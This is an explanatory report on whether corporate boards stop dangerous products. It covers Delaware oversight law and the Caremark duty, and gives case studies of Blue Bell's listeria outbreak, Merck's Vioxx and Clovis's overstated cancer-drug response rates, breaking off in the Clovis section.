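# Do corporate boards stop dangerous products? Evidence from food, drugs, aircraft, social media and AI

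## What a board can do about a dangerous product

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for directing it. Shareholders elect the board, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and other top executives, known as management, run the company day to day. Because management answers to the board, the board has the legal power to delay or stop the sale of almost any product, such as a drug, an aircraft or an AI model. Lawyers and scholars disagree about how much boards restrain companies in practice.

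Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of" its board. In a large company, the directors supervise the people who run the business. A single director can't order anything alone, because the board acts by a majority vote of the directors present. A quorum is normally a majority of the board's members, so if six directors attend a meeting of an eleven-member board, four votes can halt a product. The board can also delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, which may have only one member.

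Shareholders also have power over the board. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason, so directors who defy a controlling shareholder (a person or body with enough votes to choose the directors) may lose their seats. A company's charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, which is how a trust or a nonprofit can gain seats on a company's board.

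### What reaches the board

Using company filings, the executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) found that boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had an average of 10.7 directors. Of these, 9.2 were independent, meaning that they were not employees and had no significant business or family tie to the company or its executives. The chief executive also chaired the board at 39% of the companies, down from 73% in 2004. Boards met an average of 7.1 times a year, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, and the median was six. Smaller listed companies have similar boards. Jones (2025), in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, found that most boards have eight to twelve directors and three or four committees. In Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), 37% of the year's new directors were current or former chief executives and 27% came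 from finance.

Committees do much of a board's detailed work, and the audit committee typically meets more often than the full board. The New York Stock Exchange requires committees for audit, executive pay and the nomination of directors, but not for product safety. In Spencer Stuart's 2025 count, 15% of S&P 500 boards had a committee for environment, health and safety, up from 8% in 2015. These committees were most common in utilities (45%) and energy (43%). The share was 8% in health care, 1% in information technology and zero in communication services, the sector that includes social media. The health-care figure somewhat understates the attention drug and device companies give to safety, since 45% of health-care boards have a science and technology committee that may take it up.

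Most product launches never come before directors. Allen (1996) observed in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, the founding opinion on directors' duty to supervise, that most corporate decisions get no attention from the board. By law the board has to authorize only the most significant acts, such as mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. A new product reaches directors if it needs a very large investment, changes the company's strategy, or is already in trouble. Otherwise executives decide, sometimes several levels below the top. A board can reserve launch decisions to itself, but it has to do so in advance.

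### The steps of restraint

A board that is worried about a product has six steps open to it, in rough order of severity:

1. Learn of the danger, from management, an internal hotline, a regulator or the press.
2. Ask for more evidence, from management or from outside experts whom the board hires.
3. Attach conditions, such as a warning label, further tests, a narrower group of customers or regular reports back.
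4. Delay the launch until management has met the conditions.
5. Halt the product, by refusing to launch it or by withdrawing it from sale.
6. Replace the chief executive.

The later steps all depend on the first, and here directors rely heavily on the people they supervise. Executives know more about a product than directors do, a gap called information asymmetry. In a 2026 survey by the trade publication Corporate Board Member, 53% of directors said they do not often receive real-time data between meetings. If a board meets six times a year, two months can pass between meetings. The Delaware Code also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, adds that directors should review such information critically.

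Boards can agree on conditions more easily than on any other step, but conditions are hard to enforce. Caremark, the company in the 1996 case, supplied infusions, growth hormone and other treatments to patients at home, and federal investigators suspected it of paying doctors for referrals. The company relied heavily on conditions in response. From September 1992 regional heads had to approve every contract with a physician, and in 1993 the company added head-office approval of payments, an ethics manual and a confidential hotline. A 1994 federal indictment nonetheless alleged that payments to one Minneapolis doctor, totaling more than $1.1 million, had continued through 1993.

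A board can delay or halt a product by majority vote. Directors can vote by telephone, or act without a meeting if they all consent in writing, so procedure is rarely the obstacle. The procedure for dismissing a chief executive is just as simple, but publicly acknowledged dismissals are uncommon. In Spencer Stuart's 2025 count of departing S&P 500 chief executives, 87% retired or stepped down voluntarily, though that figure can include departures the board privately requested.

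### What the law demands of directors

Directors run little legal risk whether they halt a profitable product or approve a risky one, because the business judgment rule protects both decisions. The rule is a presumption that judges will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and they acted with due care and in good faith. Allen explained that a judge may think a decision "stupid" or even "egregious" and still have no ground for holding the directors liable, so long as their process was rational or they made a good-faith effort to serve the company. He reasoned that investors who spread their money across many companies want some of those companies to take risks, and that directors who had to pay personally for failed gambles would take too few. That reasoning fits financial losses better than physical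 harm, because patients and passengers cannot spread their risk as investors can.

The one firm limit on directors is that they may not have the company break the law to make a profit. They seldom have to pay damages for carelessness. Delaware judges find a breach of the duty of care only for gross negligence, and a company's charter may free its directors from paying damages even then. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, so a claim for damages from directors over a harmful product usually centers on whether they acted in good faith.

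Shareholders make that argument in a derivative suit, a lawsuit they bring on the company's behalf, often against its directors. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so shareholders must first ask the directors to sue or allege specific facts showing that the directors could not consider the request impartially, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Many suits end at this stage, before the plaintiffs can question any witnesses.

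Plaintiffs in such cases usually complain that the directors paid no attention. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing. Allen read that ruling narrowly and concluded that directors must at least attempt in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate reporting system. Ten years later Justice Holland (2006), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Stone v. Ritter*, settled the test for this oversight duty, also known as the Caremark duty. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a red flag. A red flag is a warning of harm or lawbreaking that reaches the board and calls for a response. On either ground, the plaintiffs must show that the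 directors knew they were not doing their duty.

The directors won both of the cases that established the test. Caremark paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, but Allen saw a "very low probability" that its directors had breached their duty, and he approved a settlement consisting of promises about compliance. In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth paid $50 million after a Ponzi scheme run through its accounts exposed its employees' failure to report suspicious transactions. The compliance officer had reported to the board every year, and a board committee had overseen the compliance program every quarter. Although the program had worked badly, the plaintiffs conceded that no red flag had reached the directors. The court affirmed the dismissal.

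Holland gave two reasons for requiring proof of bad faith. Employees can break the law even under a conscientious board, so a bad outcome does not prove a bad motive, and a lower bar would deter capable people from serving as directors. Kershaw (2025), in *Where Is the Care in Caremark?*, finds the standard "exceptionally undemanding" because it requires directors to do only what they think they should. The standard also leaves judges unable to say what the wider community may expect of a board. He argues that judges have in practice been reintroducing an objective standard of care without admitting it.

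Recent cases suggest that the duty has more force than it once had. According to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025), lawyers long regarded it as a "toothless tiger", but now virtually every corporate fiasco brings a suit. The 2019 Marchand ruling, over contaminated Blue Bell ice cream, was a turning point. Judges cannot observe what directors were thinking, so they infer bad faith from how clear the warnings were, how closely the warnings matched the harm that followed, and how plain the legal obligation was. They also consider whether the danger was a mission-critical risk, one so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it.

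The oversight duty may do little, however, about a dangerous product that is legal. Shapira considers it unsettled whether the duty covers business risks or only clearly illegal conduct. The duty therefore probably constrains companies most when they sell food, drugs or aircraft, which have detailed safety rules, and least when they sell a technology that few rules yet cover.

Some companies have addressed this gap by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company's conduct affects. Directors of a PBC are thus explicitly allowed to give up some profit for safety, but outsiders have almost no way to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the balancing requirement creates no duty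 to the people affected, and a decision stands if it is informed, disinterested and not so poor that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the requirement, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At an unlisted PBC worth $100 billion, a 2% stake would be worth roughly $2 billion.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

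Most of what outsiders know about boards and dangerous products comes from failures. After a disaster, shareholders inspect the company's records and sue, and judges quote the minutes. If directors ask hard questions about a product and management drops it, nobody sues and the minutes stay in the company's files. Suppose a hundred boards hear of a serious hazard and ninety act in time. The public will learn only about the other ten, and the record will look the same as if those ten were the only boards that had ever heard of a hazard.

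Board documents that do become public also need careful reading. A law firm's guide for directors, published on the legal commentary site Mondaq, recommends that minutes record that directors asked questions and the general nature of those questions, partly to help defend against oversight suits. Minutes written this way are more likely to show that directors were diligent than that they had doubts. Gaps in the minutes can count against a board. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the law firm Duane Morris reported, the judge drew inferences in the shareholder's favor from what the minutes left out. But the judge was ruling on whether the suit could proceed, a stage at which judges give plaintiffs the benefit of the doubt, and the ruling did not establish what happened in the board's meetings.

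Outsiders may see less of companies' internal records in future. Delaware amended its law in 2025, and shareholders who inspect records are now limited mainly to minutes, materials given to the board and financial statements. To get anything more, such as executives' emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records*. An executive's private warning will therefore be harder to find if it never made it into the board's papers. In early 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law's separate provisions on deals involving conflicts of interest (Carrier Management, 2026).

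Two views of boards fit this patchy record. The first is that boards mostly ratify what management has decided. Kershaw describes the typical outside director as someone with a limited understanding of the company, who attends infrequent meetings to discuss papers that other people prepared and presented. Such a director hears about a hazard late, as management describes it, and often with management's recommendation. By then the company has spent money on the product and told customers about it, so asking for another report is far easier than voting to stop.

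The other view is that boards restrain risk in ways outsiders rarely see. They choose the chief executive and set the chief executive's pay, and an executive who expects directors to ask about safety tests will run the tests first, or will never propose the product. Such a board might go for years without voting anything down. Boards have also become more formally independent. In Spencer Stuart's 2025 count, 42% of S&P 500 boards had an independent chair, up from 9% in 2004. The difficulty with this view is that a board that never asked about a hazard and was lucky leaves the same blank record as one that quietly headed off a hazard.

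Researchers can partly get around the problem by studying minutes from companies that were not in trouble, or by comparing companies with different kinds of board. In a single case, the useful facts are what the board was told and when, what it did, and who stopped or changed the product. If a company withdraws a product soon after its directors discuss it, a regulator may already have forced the decision, and the minutes alone will not always show that.

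## Blue Bell ice cream and the threat of suing directors

Blue Bell Creameries, of Brenham, Texas, is one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In 2015 health officials traced an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can kill people with weak immune systems, to its products. Three people died. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and sued the directors, which lets readers compare what managers knew with what the board discussed. Most of the public account comes from the shareholder's complaint, as summarized in Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The suit settled, so no trial tested the allegations, but the opinion quotes the minutes.

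### Two years of positive tests

The Kruse family had run Blue Bell since 1919. Paul Kruse became chief executive in 2004 and succeeded his father as chair of the board in 2014. He and his cousin Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations, were responsible for plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama.

From 2009, inspectors repeatedly found conditions in which bacteria could spread. That July, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into cartons and onto wafers at the Texas plant and reported it to Kruse. FDA inspectors returned in May 2010 and listed ten violations, including another drip. State health inspectors found problems at the Alabama plant every year from 2010 to 2014, and a 2012 inspection in Oklahoma found equipment handled in ways that risked contamination. Five of the company's own tests were positive for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. These included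 repeated positives on consecutive samples, a sign that cleaning was not getting rid of the bacteria.

Little of this appears in the minutes.

| Board meeting | What managers were learning | What the minutes contain |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2014 | Five positive listeria tests in 2013; an outside laboratory's positive results of January 20 and 24 | Nothing on listeria |
| April 29, 2014 | More positive tests in Oklahoma; three tests for coliform bacteria far above legal limits | Plant operations "discussed briefly"; a good report from the state environmental agency |
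| September 30, 2014 | Continuing positive tests | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | A notice on February 13 that Texas officials had found listeria in Blue Bell products | Nothing on listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | Positive swabs at the Texas plant on February 19 and 21 | The FDA and Texas inspectors were working on a recall; more information would follow |
| March 25, 2015 | A link between Blue Bell products and patients in Kansas | A resolution supporting Kruse, management and employees |

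The full board therefore first discussed listeria about two years after tests began to come back positive, though Kruse, its chair, had known much earlier. After the February 25 meeting, the directors arranged no emergency meetings to follow the problem and left the response to management.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Blue Bell Creameries Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $19.35 Million*, the company at first told its drivers to take two products off store shelves but did not tell customers why. The shareholder described this in the complaint as a limited recall, but federal prosecutors said it was not a recall. Texas officials then reported listeria in a third product, and Blue Bell again gave customers no formal notice. Public recall notices came on March 13, after federal tests matched a strain in one product to the strain that had infected five patients at a Kansas hospital.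 Blue Bell announced a second recall on March 23 and recalled all its products on April 20. It closed all its plants for cleaning and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

By February 2015, even a vigorous board could have done little for the known victims. Food Safety News' *CDC Says Its Investigation Into Listeria Outbreak is Over* reported that ten people in four states fell ill between January 2010 and January 2015. All ten were sick before Texas officials contacted the company. The directors' real opportunity came in 2013 and 2014, when managers were receiving the positive tests and the board was hearing about a good audit. Outsiders ended the sales. South Carolina's health department alerted Texas, and the federal agencies connected the ice cream to the patients.

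Blue Bell pleaded guilty to two misdemeanors and paid $17.25 million in criminal penalties, plus $2.1 million to settle civil claims over sales to federal facilities. Prosecutors also charged Kruse with fraud, alleging that he had employees blame an unspecified machine fault for the missing products. At Kruse's 2022 trial, Richard Dickson, who by then ran the company, testified that Kruse had told him "we're not quite ready" to disclose the problem, according to DairyReporter's *Ex-Blue Bell boss Paul Kruse strikes plea deal* (2023). Dickson was also one of the directors the shareholder had sued. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the jury could not agree on a verdict and that Kruse later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor with a $100,000 fine. That offense requires no proof of intent or knowledge, as The Texas Lawbook noted, so the plea did not establish a cover-up.

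The board had a chance to curb Kruse's power after the outbreak. The shutdown had left Blue Bell short of cash, and a new investor gained the right to name a director who would have five votes. In February 2016 that director, Bill Reimann, proposed that someone other than Kruse, the chief executive, should chair the board. The directors agreed, but Kruse threatened to resign. They voted again and gave him back both roles, with only Reimann and one other director opposed.

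### The ruling in Marchand v. Barnhill

Jack Marchand, the shareholder, sued in 2017. Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, dismissed the case the following year. The judge pointed out that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and outside auditors, and that Kruse and Bridges regularly briefed the board on operations. The judge thought Marchand was really complaining that the monitoring had worked badly, which is not a breach under the Caremark test.

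The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2019. Chief Justice Strine separated the monitoring that managers did from the monitoring that the board did, and found no sign of the second. Before the outbreak, on the facts alleged, Blue Bell had:

- no board committee responsible for food safety;
- no rule requiring management to tell the board about food safety practices, risks or reports;
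- no schedule, such as once a quarter, on which the board would consider food safety;
- no regular discussion of food safety at board meetings.

The minutes also gave no indication that management had passed on its warnings, although it had passed on some favorable news.

These gaps were enough because Blue Bell made essentially one product, ice cream. Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical", and lawyers have used the phrase for such risks ever since. A board has wide discretion over how it monitors risk, but it has to try, and judges have to infer bad faith from the circumstances. The importance of the risk affects that inference. If a board has no arrangements for hearing about a minor risk, the most likely explanation is that nobody thought of it. That is much harder to believe when an ice cream company's board has no arrangements for hearing about contamination.

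The directors argued that Blue Bell had complied with food regulations and that inspectors visited regularly. Strine answered that such rules are mostly aimed at managers, so complying with them is little evidence of what the board did. The directors also cited the operational briefings they received. Strine wrote that management will mention operations at almost any board meeting, and that the duty would be "a chimera" if this were enough to satisfy it.

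The Supreme Court also revived the claims against Kruse and Bridges. Marchand had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors who held eight of the board's 15 votes, and the lower court had counted only seven. Strine added an eighth, that of W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief who had spent 28 years at Blue Bell. The Kruse family had led the fundraising that put Rankin's name on a college building. Rankin had sided with Reimann against Kruse in 2016, but Strine reasoned that suing a friend is much harder than voting against him.

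The ruling requires less of boards than its tone suggests. Strine said he was not judging whether a board's system worked. He cited with approval the 2015 dismissal of a suit against General Motors' directors over conduct that had led to customers' injuries and deaths. General Motors had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the plaintiffs argued that it should have had a better one. So even when customers die, a board with a poor system may be safer in court than a board with none.

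Marchand won only the right to question witnesses and demand documents. The parties then settled for more than $60 million, of which $9 million went to lawyers (Montgomery, *$60M Blue Bell Listeria Settlement Gets Chancery Court Nod*, 2020).

### How many suits survive

Plaintiffs did well for about a year after the ruling. In *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw* (2022), Nathaniel Stuhlmiller and Brian Mammarella, lawyers at a firm that had represented Kruse and Bridges, counted 21 published trial-court rulings between June 2019 and November 2022 on whether to dismiss oversight claims. Suits survived in four of the first nine rulings but only one of the next twelve, so the survival rate fell from 44% to 8%. With so few rulings, two or three different outcomes would have changed these rates considerably.

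At least four more suits have gone ahead since that count ended, bringing the total since *Marchand* to at least nine. One concerned Walmart's part in the opioid epidemic, but the judge decided only that the plaintiffs had sued in time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart’s Officers and Directors* (2023). Another, against Meta's directors, reached trial in July 2025, perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to do so, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In September 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed claims over illegal overdraft fees at Regions Financial, a bank that had paid $191 million under a consent order while denying the order's findings. The same month it allowed most of a case against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug maker, for failing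 to oversee compliance with FDA rules, according to Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. The current success rate is uncertain because there is no comparable count of dismissals after 2022.

Successful suits differ from failed ones mostly in that the company broke the law. All five successful suits that Stuhlmiller and Mammarella counted involved a regulatory violation, and one arose from criminal charges over contaminated cancer drugs. A suit over a cyberattack on a software company failed, even though security was plainly critical to its business and the plaintiffs alleged that it had disregarded warnings from government agencies. The company had broken no law, and the judge reasoned that harm from a business risk is harder to blame on the board because it has many causes, some of them outside the company (in that case, Russian hackers).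 Breaking an industry's voluntary safety standard has not been enough either. In practice, a "mission-critical" risk therefore has to be regulated as well as critical. The board of a company that sells a hazardous product no statute covers has much less to fear from shareholders than Blue Bell's board did.

### Who pays

Directors very rarely pay out of their own pockets. Company charters normally excuse directors from damages for honest carelessness. Delaware doesn't let charters excuse bad faith, but Fiegenbaum reports in *Caremark's Fractured State* that almost half of the other states let companies shield directors from all liability when their only fault is defective oversight.

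When a suit settles for money, an insurer usually pays. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance for this purpose, and the Delaware Code allows it to cover losses that the company could not lawfully reimburse. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a court has made a final finding of it. This gives defendants a strong reason to settle before judgment, as well as plaintiffs who want the insurer's money. The payment in a derivative settlement goes to the company, not to the people the product hurt.

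Typical settlements are also small. *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (Bulan, Davis and Hingorani, 2026) examined 164 derivative settlements from 2019 to mid-2026. Only 24% brought the company any money, with a median payment of $9.2 million in those cases, while 93% included changes to corporate governance. When the company received no money, the plaintiffs' lawyers received a median of $0.8 million. All of these suits ran alongside a class action by investors who said the company had misled them, so the sample includes many disputes unrelated to safety and leaves out oversight suits brought without such a class action. The best-known oversight cases have settled for far more, including $237 million at Boeing and $190 million at Meta.

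### Does the threat change what boards do?

Skeptics can point to the settlements, because a company can adopt all of the most common reforms without changing anything it sells. Bulan and colleagues list these reforms as extra independent directors, wider duties for committees, stronger internal monitoring and formal reports to board committees. Lawyers who advise boards also heavily emphasize records. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith*, for example, tells boards to document their oversight and their responses to red flags so that they can defend themselves. In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) analyzed every Delaware oversight case since 1996 and concluded that the supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality", since it has reshaped boardroom practice but judges rarely hold directors liable.

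The Blue Bell case partly supports this criticism. If the board had created a food safety committee in 2013 that met quarterly, Bridges could have told the committee what he told the full board in September 2014, that the audit had gone well. The directors would have had minutes documenting their oversight and probably a winning defense, but management could still have failed to tell them about the positive tests.

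The best reply is that if every positive listeria test must go to the directors, an executive can no longer decide that a result is too minor or too awkward to mention. Once the result is in the board's papers, the directors can't say that they didn't know. Ignoring a written warning is the second way to breach the oversight duty, and it is easier to prove than a failure to ask. Such reports would have given Blue Bell's board ten occasions in 2014 to ask why the cleaning was failing. The rule works only if the reports contain raw results instead of management's summary and somebody reads them.

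There is little direct evidence on how boards changed after 2019. Shiman says that practice changed, but his legal cases are better evidence of what judges did than of what boards did at companies that nobody sued. Spencer Stuart found growth in board committees for environment, health and safety, which is consistent with the idea that boards responded. But its comparison starts in 2015, four years before the ruling, and many companies set up such committees for environmental reasons.

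The fall in successful suits after 2020 is equally hard to interpret, because three different explanations would each predict it. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella suggest that boards may have improved their procedures, giving plaintiffs fewer grounds for complaint. Lawyers, encouraged by the early wins, may instead have filed weaker cases. This is quite plausible, since Shapira observes that almost every corporate fiasco now brings an oversight suit. Judges may also have become stricter with plaintiffs.

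The threat of a suit probably affects what information boards ask for more than what they decide. It gives directors a personal reason to request safety reports, because lacking them could now expose a director to a suit. Once a report arrives, the threat is a much weaker reason to halt a profitable product, since a director who discusses the warning and orders further study will usually be safe in court.

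### What shareholders can still find out

Recent oversight suits depended on shareholders' access to company records. Marchand used the minutes to show that the board had not discussed listeria, and Strine praised him for requesting them before suing. Ryan Philp, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Legal Dive that more oversight cases had survived since 2019 because shareholders searched company records thoroughly before suing. Judges had also let shareholders read emails when the formal documents were not enough, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025).

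In 2025, Delaware's Senate Bill 21 limited that access to a fixed list of formal records and made emails hard to obtain. Companies can also black out passages unrelated to the shareholder's stated purpose, as Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026) explain in *New Day, New Rules*. If the shareholder then sues, the complaint automatically incorporates the documents the company handed over, so the company's lawyers can answer a damaging line in one set of minutes with a reassuring line from another. The three lawyers, whose firm advises companies, welcome the change as a remedy for slow and invasive demands. Another corporate law firm, McDermott Will & Emery (2025), warned before the bill passed that it would take away "a potent tool" for uncovering wrongdoing by boards.

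The Delaware Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the new limits on records are constitutional. It upheld the law's conflict-of-interest provisions in *Rutledge v. Clearway* but noted that the records provisions were not before it. Lower courts have begun to apply the limits strictly. In *Mendoza v. Distributed Creation*, a shareholder in a private company showed two proper reasons for wanting records and still received little more than a list of shareholders and a narrow set of board papers. A document that would merely help the shareholder's analysis does not qualify, according to a November 2026 summary by the law firm Sidley.

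Marchand could probably have brought much the same case under the new rules, because his evidence was that the minutes recorded no board discussion of safety, and shareholders can still request minutes. The changes will help companies most if their minutes regularly record that the board discussed safety but give few details. If the minutes state that management "updated the board on safety", a shareholder may need the emails to learn whether the update mentioned the positive tests.

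A second change in the same law may keep some cases from getting that far. Courts must now apply a stronger presumption that directors of listed companies are impartial if they meet the stock exchange's definition of independence. A&O Shearman reported that in June 2026 a Delaware judge applied this presumption when considering whether a board could fairly decide to sue one of its own members. Blue Bell was not listed, so the presumption would not have protected Rankin. But a shareholder of a listed company who needs one more director to reach a majority, as Marchand did, will now find it harder to challenge that director's impartiality.

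Regulators and prosecutors do not depend on shareholders' inspection rights to get evidence. The account of Blue Bell's drivers quietly clearing the shelves and Dickson's testimony about Kruse both came from the criminal case. If a company has broken no criminal law, there may be no such investigation, and outsiders may only ever see the minutes.

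## Merck, Clovis and Purdue: three drug-company boards

Blue Bell's directors could say that managers had kept the listeria tests from them. Directors at three drug companies would have found it harder to claim ignorance. Merck's directors could read about the heart risks of the company's painkiller Vioxx in the newspapers. Clovis's directors reviewed trial results for its main cancer drug at every board meeting. At Purdue, which made the opioid OxyContin, the Sackler family owned the company, controlled the board and received regular reports of misuse.

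The evidence on these three companies varies in quality. Merck paid for the best-known inquiry into Vioxx. The fullest accounts of Clovis and Purdue come from plaintiffs who quoted board documents at length but never proved their claims against the directors at trial. Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes, however, so some facts about the company are not in dispute.

### Vioxx and the missing placebo

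Merck began selling Vioxx in the United States in 1999 as a painkiller that would cause fewer ulcers and less internal bleeding than older drugs. Sales reached $2.5 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

Research had suggested before the launch that Vioxx might endanger the heart. In a Merck-funded study in 1997, Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania found that the drug interfered with a hormone that thins the blood and relaxes blood vessels. He took the results to Merck before publishing them. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* reports that he had to resist requests to tone down his conclusion, and that Merck followed up the finding without inviting him to help.

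Evidence from patients came in 2000 from a trial named VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Bombardier and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that November that the Vioxx group had about half as many serious stomach problems. But 0.4% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. The article left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which brought the totals to 20 with Vioxx and 4 with naproxen. According to Pink Sheet's *Merck's Vioxx Conduct Receives Passing Grade In Review By Outside Firm*, the journal later concluded that the article had misrepresented the heart results and that Merck had known of additional cases before publication. The academic authors replied that the three heart attacks occurred after a cutoff date set in advance.

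Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx did no harm. VIGOR could not show whether this was true because nobody in it took a placebo. But if naproxen accounted for the whole difference in heart attacks, it must have prevented about four-fifths of them, far more than aspirin does. A director with no medical training could have asked why Merck did not run a placebo trial.

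Advisers to the FDA discussed the heart risk in February 2001, the New York Times covered it in May, and a paper in the Journal of the American Medical Association followed in August. Merck's directors could therefore have learned about the heart attacks from public sources, but they probably got the naproxen explanation from management. Little is publicly known about what they heard in board meetings before 2004, but Merck kept selling the drug and never completed a trial designed mainly to measure its effect on the heart.

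Management meanwhile sent bulletins telling the sales force how to reassure doctors. Sales staff showed doctors a "Cardiovascular Card" that made Vioxx look 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs and omitted the VIGOR results. In September 2001, the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about its promotion of Vioxx. Merck added the heart results to the drug's label in April 2002, two years after it got them.

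The answer finally came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck was testing whether Vioxx stopped colon polyps from returning. The 2,586 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that 46 patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or another clotting problem, compared with 26 on the placebo. The yearly rate was 1.50 cases per 100 patients on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. The gap appeared after about 18 months of treatment, and naproxen could not explain it because nobody in the comparison group was taking that drug.

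A board of outside safety monitors tracking the results as they came in recommended in September 2004 that Merck stop the trial. Merck's management, under the chief executive Raymond Gilmartin, told the FDA on September 28 that it would withdraw Vioxx, and two days later it announced the withdrawal, which no regulator had ordered. The monitors' recommendation prompted the withdrawal, but what the directors did that week is poorly documented. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

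### The Martin report

After the withdrawal, Merck's board appointed a special committee of six outside directors. The committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, according to Claims Journal (2006). Martin's team interviewed employees, read internal documents and consulted experts. He delivered his report in July 2006 and the board published it that September, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2007). The inquiry took 20 months and cost $21 million.

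Martin found "no basis" for the claim that senior executives had knowingly endangered patients to protect profits. *Merck Inquiry Backs Conduct Over Vioxx* (Berenson, 2006) presents the verdict as almost wholly favorable, with Merck having behaved "more or less perfectly". But Martin also faulted Merck for "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the danger, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Merck Did Nothing Wrong Martin Report Says* observed that much of the blame fell on the sales team, leaving the company's leaders clear of flagrant wrongdoing.

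Critics doubted that a law firm paid by Merck would have reached a different conclusion. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer who was not involved in the Vioxx litigation, told the Los Angeles Times, "We're not paid to be impartial." Berenson, who covered Vioxx for the New York Times, said the report "reads like a defense brief", according to Farsetta. Nobody had directly asked the investigators whether they had conflicts of interest with Merck. A partner at the firm said professional ethics would have required them to disclose any. William Bowen, the director who chaired the special committee, replied that Merck had no influence on the findings, and that Martin had reached unfavorable conclusions in an earlier corporate inquiry the two had worked on together.

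The question the board asked is a bigger problem than who paid for the investigation. Bowen explained that the board mainly wanted to know whether senior people had "knowingly" put patients at risk in ways they should not have. An executive who sincerely believed the naproxen theory would pass that test, however weak the theory was. Martin was also asked to examine the conduct of senior management, not of the directors who hired him, so his findings cannot clear the directors of having accepted a convenient explanation for four years.

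### Clovis and the unconfirmed responses

Merck's data could be read two ways, but the trial rules at Clovis Oncology were supposed to prevent that kind of doubt. Clovis, a small Colorado company, had no products on sale and depended on investors' money. Its most promising drug was rociletinib, a treatment for a form of lung cancer that no approved drug targeted. Clovis estimated the market at $3 billion a year. AstraZeneca was developing a rival drug, Tagrisso. This account of what followed relies mostly on *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019), a ruling in which a Delaware judge had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true.

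The main measure of rociletinib's success was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrank by a meaningful amount. Clovis had adopted a standard set of rules, RECIST, which the shareholders read as counting a response only if a later scan confirmed it. Clovis publicized a rate of about 60%, which included unconfirmed responses. The confirmed rate turned out to be between 28% and 34%.

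The board's papers contained repeated signs of the gap.

| Date | What the directors saw | What Clovis told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 58%, with a note that it would improve as patients got their second and third scans | 58%, on investor calls and in an August press release |
| Autumn 2014 | 63%, partly unconfirmed, beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso; another presentation marked "Unconfirmed" | 67%, in a November press release |
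| December 2014 | A forecast of less than 60%, possibly less than 50% | Earlier figures, repeated in the annual report that directors signed in February |
| April 2015 | 53.3% in the best group of patients, 37.1% in others | 59%, in the New England Journal of Medicine |
| October 2015 | 46%, labeled as a mix of unconfirmed and confirmed | 60%, in a press release of November 5 |

On July 7, 2015, management received final trial data that put the rate even lower, at 42%. A week later Clovis raised $316 million by selling shares. The prospectus, which every director had signed, gave the rate as 60%. The directors may not have seen the 42% figure, but their April slides had shown no rate above 53.3%.

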